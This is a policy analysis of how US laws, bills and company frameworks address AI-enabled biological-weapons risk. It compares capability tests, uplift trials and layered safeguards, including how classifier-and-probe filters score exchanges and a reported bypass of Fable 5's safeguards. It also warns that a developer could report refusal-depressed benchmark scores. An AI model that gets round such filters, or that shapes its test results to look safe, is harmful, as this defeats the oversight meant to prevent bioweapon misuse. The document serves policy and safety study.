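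PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says the approach closely mirrors the requirement Trump had revoked, but there is little resemblance on biology, which the new order does not mention. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order would therefore not cover a model that could coach a beginner through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

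Under the 2023 order, officials read the results of a company's own tests. The new scheme could go further in one respect, because direct access to a model would let officials run tests themselves. They could perhaps test for biological capability at the same time, but the new order does not require this, and a company's terms of access may limit what they can do.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

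Ten days after Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, invoking national-security export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026). The directive required the company to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

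Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government has not published the directive. Most public information about the reasons for it therefore comes from Anthropic. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, the company said that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, already known software flaws, which it argued other public models could also find. The only concern Anthropic described was therefore about hacking. The government may have had other reasons, but nothing public shows that biology was one of them.

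Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). By then, Commerce had already reversed the decision. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that the controls were first eased to let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5, then fully withdrawn within days. Access returned on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to safeguards that Anthropic had added, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

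The episode shows that the government can force a commercial model off the market without a law written for AI. It could presumably do the same over a biological risk. But a developer trying to avoid this would learn almost nothing from the case about how strong its safeguards must be.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would replace this kind of improvisation with a set procedure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

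| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over 36 months, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
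| Very large | Over 36 months, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The "large" tier would include companies that spend heavily but sell little, which the states' revenue test can miss. The bill has no lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, and it would cover only models trained on broad data, so specialised biological tools would be excluded.

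**Biological risk.** The bill keeps the state laws' thresholds for casualties and property damage, but it requires "assistance that is not publicly available" with a weapon instead of "expert-level assistance". Patiently coaching someone in basic methods might therefore count, even though an expert wouldn't need the help. But if anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is already publicly available. The bill rules out this argument for information by disregarding what other foundation models can supply, but it does not clearly do so for assistance.

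**Testing.** The bill would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The developer would also have to publish its risk assessments and their results by the time it released a model. These duties follow the state laws. The bill goes further by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements could stop companies from making promises too vague for anyone to show they were broken. The bill itself names no biological test, so its effect on biological risks would depend on the regulations.

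**Licensed verifiers.** As in Illinois, an annual audit would check whether large developers had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their frameworks, risk monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It could hire specialists for part of the work, such as a biosecurity group to examine the biological tests. It would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

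Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply in biology. A developer could argue that a model will save so many lives by speeding up drug discovery that even a noticeable chance of an engineered outbreak is acceptable. The bill gives no method for comparing the two, so competent verifiers could disagree about the same evidence.

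The bill does not expressly require companies to filter answers, store prompts or check who their users are. A verifier could still conclude that a company needs logs to monitor biological misuse adequately, and recommend that it keep them. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response was adequate.

**Incident reports.** The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell the police if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike the state laws, it would make theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody has been hurt. This matters for biology because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters. But misuse of a model still in the developer's hands would be reportable only after it has caused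 harm, as in the state laws.

Commerce might also hear of some near misses from verifiers. A verifier would have to report within seven days if new information led it to decide that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Repeated failures of a biology filter could lead to such a report, but only at a very large developer.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days, and the developer could seek a hearing and later go to court. An order could, for example, permit a model only with a specified safeguard or only for certain kinds of user, so this is the only provision through which the government could directly impose a biology filter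 or a vetting requirement. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million for each day, compared with $1 million for most other violations.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the action against Anthropic, because nobody outside the government knows the grounds for that action.

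King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it leaves the technical standards to verifiers, who can update them as practices change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. ARI also criticises the lack of any route for whistleblowers. Its first objection seems right about the release itself, since no verifier has to approve a model beforehand. The emergency power would let the government intervene afterwards, but by then users may already have had the help they wanted.

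### Other bills and policies on AI and biology

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3952, is much milder. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced it in February. It would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within NIST that works with companies on voluntary standards. The center's many tasks would include examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For this, it would rely on public information and whatever companies chose to provide. Its work could help produce a common testing method, which the mandatory proposals lack, but developers would not have to use it.

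The Congressional Research Service lists two further Senate bills. S. 4069 aims to promote AI models trained on biological data by having NIST set standards for making datasets ready for training. S. 4363 would have the next federal biodefence assessment consider the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant laws. As the Service describes them, neither bill would impose duties on the developers of commercial models.

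All of these bills are still proposals as of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the House bill, H.R. 9925, still in committee in September, and PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) showed S. 3952 at the same stage in July. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The executive branch has meanwhile tightened the rules on laboratories. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against high-risk life sciences research, which covers plans to make or modify certain dangerous agents, even if a computer produced the design. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could design such agents, unless a country or other entity of concern takes part. A November 2026 policy on screening DNA orders puts the burden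 on suppliers and their customers. Apart from the exception for entities of concern, both policies regulate the physical step of turning a design into a real organism rather than the development of AI models.

### Anthropic's framework

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for federal law, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. It would apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. These developers would have to test for four risks, including biological weapons, and publish a summary of the results.

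A developer would also publish a risk report every six months, covering what its models can do, how someone might misuse them, the safeguards against each misuse and the risk that remains. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information. At least one independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. This goes further than the Illinois audit, because the evaluator would judge the company's reasoning as well as its compliance. Because companies may look for lenient evaluators, the framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

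Its incident rule is weaker and would give developers 15 days to report, as in California, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. For biological misuse, harm from a catastrophic risk would again trigger the duty to report.

The framework does offer another way to deal with failed attempts. It calls for channels through which governments and AI developers would share intelligence about CBRN threats with each other. Developers and biotechnology companies could also share it with one another. A developer could then warn a competitor about a user it had banned, and the government could tell developers what kinds of activity to look for. Companies might fear that sharing would expose them to lawsuits or breach competition law, so the framework asks for legal safe harbours and antitrust exemptions.

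This idea is promising because it does not require anyone to have been hurt first. But the framework does not specify how strong a suspicion must be before a company passes on a user's details, how long the recipients may keep them, or how a wrongly suspected scientist could clear their name. Legal protection for companies would make those omissions more serious, since it could remove the usual remedies against careless sharing.

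Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome because it would be subject to the law it proposes. It already publishes much of what the law would require, so the new costs would fall more heavily on competitors that publish less. It would also benefit from limits on the kind of discretion that Commerce used against it in June. But some of its proposals could hurt the company, including penalties that grow with global revenue and a possible ban on releasing further models until a developer corrects its violations. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to compare each provision with the alternatives, but it doesn't justify dismissing the whole framework.

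Anthropic is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offers policymakers several options. An agency could impose remedies itself, or it might have to sue for them. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act provisionally until a court ruled, or the court could hear the case quickly.

Another possible limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing or inadequate independent evaluation, or on a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. This could matter a great deal for biology, because an agency with classified intelligence about a group seeking a pathogen could not restrict a model on that basis if the developer and a properly qualified evaluator had both judged the risk to be low.

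### How the proposals compare

| Duty | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | S. 3952 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Disclose red-team results; no express duty to test | Voluntary government access, for hacking ability | Describe and follow a method; verifier judges the largest developers | Voluntary best practices | Test for biological weapons risk; independent review |
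| Filter | Describe safeguards | None | No general duty; an emergency order could require it | Study of safeguards | Describe safeguards |
| Log | None | None | None, but the verifier assesses monitoring | None | None for biology |
| Vet | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers only | Government helps to choose early users | No general duty; an emergency order could restrict users | None | None for users of biological capabilities |
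| Report | Test results and training plans to Commerce | None | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | None | Incidents in 15 days; public risk report every six months |

Logging is covered least. Anthropic's framework encourages short-term storage of data to detect misuse, but only in its section on hacking. It gives no reason for treating biology differently, and the argument for storing data seems at least as strong for biology, since preparations for a biological attack may take months.

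### Whether federal law should displace state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described in June, would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. The bill as introduced covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

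In Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan argues that one clear national standard would protect the public without slowing innovation, and her co-sponsor Scott Peters warns of a "fifty-state patchwork". An epidemic would cross state borders, and federal agencies have far more expertise in biological weapons than a state attorney general's office. So far, though, the three states have used nearly the same text, and a developer that meets the strictest deadline and the Illinois audit requirement would satisfy most of what the others require. The patchwork argument would be stronger if other states adopted different definitions or tests.

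ARI's main objection is that the bill would limit state laws before its federal duties took effect. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the limit would apply at once, but Commerce would have until late August to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would not need a framework or an audit until March 2028. Very large developers would have a year from the licensing of the first available verifier, so their assessments might not begin until late 2028 or after. In the meantime, a company might have no enforceable duty to follow its own promises about biological safeguards. The word "new" may support an argument that existing state duties survive, but the bill forbids states to adopt or "enforce" such laws, and ARI reads it as displacing existing duties immediately.

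In limiting what states can require, the bill defines incident reporting to include any "material failure of a safety mitigation" and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm. Its own reporting duty is much narrower. Even after the gap closed, a state therefore could not require developers to report that a biology filter had failed, although federal law would not require it either. New York's new office would probably also lose the power to ask for filters' error rates, because the bill reserves disclosure of test results to the federal government.

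The bill may leave states freer to impose duties that none has tried. A law that required developers to store prompts or check the credentials of people seeking advanced biological help would not clearly fall within any of the three areas. States could also regulate businesses that build products on a model, as long as they did not regulate how developers train, test or release the model itself. ARI fears that courts could read the limits more broadly than the sponsors intend, so a state that passed such laws would risk a lawsuit.

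The opposition crosses party lines. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling pre-emption a "non-starter", and reports industry complaints that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could expose trade secrets. Anthropic's framework takes a middle position. It would have Congress displace state law only by enacting a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions the federal government takes over.

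Congress could reduce duplication without leaving a gap by pre-empting state rules only once the corresponding federal duty is in force, and only for information that federal rules require. Illinois law already takes a similar approach, letting developers comply by following an equivalent federal law once one exists.

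## Tests of biological capability before release

Most of these laws and proposals let developers choose how to test a model for biological risk. Question sets are easy to repeat on every new model, and experts can probe further than a fixed list allows. A laboratory trial can take more than a year to organise, but it comes much closer to measuring uplift than either method.

### Question sets

The best-known set of test questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 279 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, 172 of which involve images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of the AI model Beam, notes that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. They therefore measure knowledge relevant to the risk, but not whether someone could complete a weapons project.

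For each question, the person or model has to pick every correct statement from a list. A list of five statements allows 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. This is probably why virologists average only about 22%, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and internet access. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model.

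A low score on a biology test used to be more informative than a high one. If a model knew less than a virologist, it probably could not replace one as an adviser, and companies relied on this to help rule out serious risk. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, points out that this reasoning no longer applies because models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the user still has to do the physical work.

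A low score may reflect a model's refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. SecureBio combines several biological benchmarks into one index, and some newer models score lower on it than older ones from the same family because they decline risky questions. To avoid this, Anthropic took several of its scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version with the safeguards removed. A legal duty to test would have to specify which version to test. Otherwise, a developer could report a reassuring score that reflects refusals and is a poor measure of the underlying model's capabilities.

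Small differences between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software for its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. If a law had imposed extra duties at 57%, the update would have switched which of the two models the law covered.

Developers also test models on longer automated tasks, in which a model works through many steps of a design problem. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two such virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These tasks are hard to grade. Anthropic plans to retire an older test of DNA design because the automatic scoring can pass a design that would not function and reject an approach that might. Building the design would show whether it works, but safeguards are meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous pathogen.

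### Probing by experts

Specialists can notice errors in a model's answers and press it further, as a determined user would. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts in virology, biosecurity and biological and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. On panels this small, one reviewer can change the result, and another company's experts might use the same scale differently.

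The experts' comments are probably more useful than their ratings. They found the model very reliable for reviewing literature, but its first plans were too optimistic, some of its figures were guesses and others were off by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. This suggests that trained biologists get more from such a model than beginners, a difference that a multiple-choice score could not measure. Chan and colleagues likewise think that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

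Testing how much a model helps experts create something new is harder, because a realistic test would itself be dangerous research. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran a defensive exercise instead. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best of the other three teams beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. However, all five teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it contributed to the success of the teams without a plant disease specialist.

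### Trials with and without a model

Controlled trials measure uplift directly, by giving one group a model and the other only the internet. The early trials found little uplift. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain in accuracy. They also cite a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

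By 2025, written exercises were giving different results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use both the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to plans written with the Claude 4 models and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

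*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four sets those experts had attempted. But the results on written and multiple-choice questions come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. The models alone also often did better than the novices who used them, so some of the uplift may come from copying a model's answers, though someone who meant harm could do that too.

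A trial in a real laboratory produced much less dramatic results. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a common gene-therapy virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff taught the participants safety but no biology, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

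The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compares the outcome with the assumptions made in planning the trial and with a survey of biology experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction.

| Completed the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
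|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

This result is surprising, but it is weak evidence that models do not help. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with a success rate in the model group anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed baseline, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

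The more detailed results point to modest uplift. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated about a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models therefore seem unlikely to have made novices several times more successful at ordinary laboratory work, but a smaller effect is quite likely.

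Even a large effect in the laboratory would not increase the danger proportionally, because an attack involves many other steps. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A regulator could not sensibly demand a trial like this before every release. According to METR, whose account comes from a member of the trial's team, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle direct questions on biological topics, similarly warns that trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. METR suggests running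 trials perhaps twice a year to check how useful the question sets are, and using the question sets for each release in between. This works only if a company can tighten a released model's safeguards after a bad trial result, so it would not suit open-weight models.

### Whether laboratory skill is the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that benchmarks overstate the danger because the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. The Active Site trial is good evidence for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who had the models were also less convinced of their usefulness in the eighth week than in the second. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not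 know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

But the trial also weakens part of the sceptics' case. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. In a small pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, the eight participants showed no sign of uplift from Claude, but all did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work. If beginners can learn such skills from the internet, models add less, but lack of skill is also a weaker protection than many people assume.

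Some of the failures in the trial came from the models' mistakes rather than participants' poor lab technique. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid these errors even if users' lab skills did not improve. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and those now on sale are more than a year newer. Users may also get better at using the models, since 40% of participants with access to them never uploaded an image for help with a problem. However, participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so practice with a chatbot may not be enough.

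Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do technical work that looks too difficult for him. But it is weaker evidence about biology, and a single success does not show how many other people tried and failed.

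The sceptics seem right that a benchmark score should not be read as a probability of attack. Their case for relaxing safeguards is weaker, because their best evidence comes from older models and could not rule out a substantial effect even for those models.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI had to act before the laboratory trial had results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 protections, including classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous content. Within a year, Claude had gone from below the expert average on the virology test to well above it, and the planning trials had shown clear uplift. Anthropic said it "could no longer confidently rule out" meaningful help to people with basic scientific training, though it did not conclude that the model was dangerous.

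OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability and activated the safeguards for that level. The threshold was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could.

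In both cases the company required evidence of safety and added protection when the evidence was uncertain. Unnecessary safeguards frustrate scientists and cost money, but a missing safeguard could contribute to an epidemic. Classifiers also probably take months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to show danger might have to delay its product or sell it without them.

The drawback of this kind of precaution is that it is hard to reverse. No affordable test can now rule out that a model would help novices, so a developer following this rule will keep its safeguards on almost every new frontier model, whatever the next trial finds. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for novices, and treated the model as though it had. The company also said it may spend less time determining whether a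 model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. The decisive evidence on novice misuse therefore comes increasingly from tests of whether the safeguards work.

### What Anthropic's thresholds say now

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, still covers novices and known weapons. The upper threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons and has become harder to apply. Anthropic judged in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet uplift well-resourced groups developing such weapons. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

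Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes. Under the September wording, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can functionally replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. A well-funded team could then design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting any of the world's few leading specialists.

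The September wording is broader in one respect, because it drops the earlier comparison with COVID-19 and requires only the potential for catastrophic harm. But replacing a leading specialist is a more demanding condition than giving significant help. A model that let an expert team work twice as fast might never meet that condition, even though it would make the team more dangerous.

An advantage of the new wording is that a developer can test whether a model meets it by comparing specialists with generalists who have the model. The crop-disease exercise did roughly this, and the generalists nearly matched the specialists. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 remained below CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. That conclusion is defensible, since the exercise covered one plan on paper and the specialists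 still noticed details that the model had missed, but it relied heavily on the company's judgment.

Anthropic restricted access to the model's dual-use research abilities anyway, as it had for Mythos 5. It took a similar approach in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, offered to the public as Fable with strong biology safeguards and to organisations that apply for access as Mythos. The company's practice is therefore stricter than its threshold requires. This is reassuring for now, but measures taken below the threshold may be easier to withdraw than commitments in a binding framework.

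### The Code's conditions and the access testers get

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories' evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. Testers must also try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the relevant attackers could, so asking each question once and reporting a low score is not enough. The testing team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the field. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would be evidence of this.

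Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, information, time and resources. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder for them to learn the questions and train the model for the test.

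| Condition | What the Code asks for | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | The one with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Anthropic's human testers generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards removed |
| Time | Enough for the method, with at least 20 business days given as an example | Companies typically have days or a few weeks between final training and deployment, according to METR |
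| Independence | Outside evaluators as well as internal ones | Access varies by developer and companies often define the scope, according to SecureBio |

The 20 days are guidance, not a minimum, so a signatory could defend a shorter period for a simple question set. Twenty days would be too short for a laboratory trial, since Active Site's participants needed 39 days for their sessions alone. Companies can gain time by testing versions from earlier in training, as Anthropic does, but the final model may be more capable.

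Government institutes also test models before release. Anthropic has worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and says it has benefited greatly. Governments know more than any company about what hostile groups are planning, which should help them choose realistic tests. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can decline or limit them. SecureBio complains that nothing obliges developers to act on what outside testers find. Europe comes closer to this, because the AI Office can challenge a signatory's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

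Outsiders can also review a company's reasoning without repeating its tests. METR used non-public material from Anthropic to review the part of the company's February risk report on AI that automates research. METR (2026) publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The review did not cover biology, but the same arrangement would be especially useful there because much of the evidence cannot be made public.

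### Publishing sensitive results

Once a test question is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and participants in a trial can look it up. Zhang and colleagues ended data collection early for one public question set after some participants found the questions online. Keeping questions secret avoids this, but outsiders then cannot judge their quality. Results can also be sensitive, because a report that identified the exact stage of a weapons project at which a model is most useful would help people pursuing such a project.

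Active Site let an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security decide whether to publish, and the board authorised publication after assessing the risks. The trial's two funders each had a representative on the board. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, has members that sold the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and there is no sign that they suppressed anything. Under a legal duty to publish, people with no commercial stake should still make such decisions, particularly when the results are unwelcome.

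Companies face the same conflict of interest when they redact their own reports. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says the company removes text that might directly increase the risk of misuse, or that might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Some outside reviewers see the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This check is useful, but it would be stronger if the reviewers could publish their objections and the company gave its reason for each redaction.

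Much of what readers need to know about these tests is not dangerous to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that documenting test methods lets third parties review them, and compares three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. A developer can state which version of a model it tested, how many people took part, what it compared the model with and how uncertain the result is, without disclosing the questions. It can reserve the questions, transcripts and step-by-step findings for independent evaluators and the regulator.

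## Trials of filters on prompts and answers

Anthropic and OpenAI added biology filters to their strongest models as a precaution, and protection against misuse by novices has since depended heavily on how well those filters work. A stricter filter usually lets through fewer dangerous answers but blocks more legitimate requests from scientists, so a trial has to count both kinds of error.

### How the layers fit together

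Developers start by training the model itself to refuse, giving it examples of requests to decline, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and rewarding it for declining similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this changes how a model behaves without removing what it knows, so some prompts can still draw out that knowledge.

Classifiers check prompts and answers during the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company writes a list of allowed and prohibited content, which it calls a constitution. It uses Claude to generate many example prompts and answers from the list, then trains the classifier on them. To change what the filter blocks, the company rewrites the list and retrains the classifier.

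Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage version that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers. A probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, estimates whether the exchange is harmful. This costs almost nothing because the model has already done the computing. If the estimate passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

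final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A high final score stops the answer. Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic, scoring exchanges in the background. Of all exchanges, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first is a quick check of whether the content concerns biology.

After the exchange, software and sometimes staff review flagged conversations, which the company has to store for a time. This review comes too late to block an answer, but it can lead the company to ban a user or fix the filter.

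Not every model has all these layers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* lists real-time classifiers among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had a less extensive set, which included trained refusals and a channel for reporting flaws.

### Passing questions to a weaker model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), introduced an alternative to refusing flagged requests. The system passes them to a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. Fable 5 therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to the less capable model.

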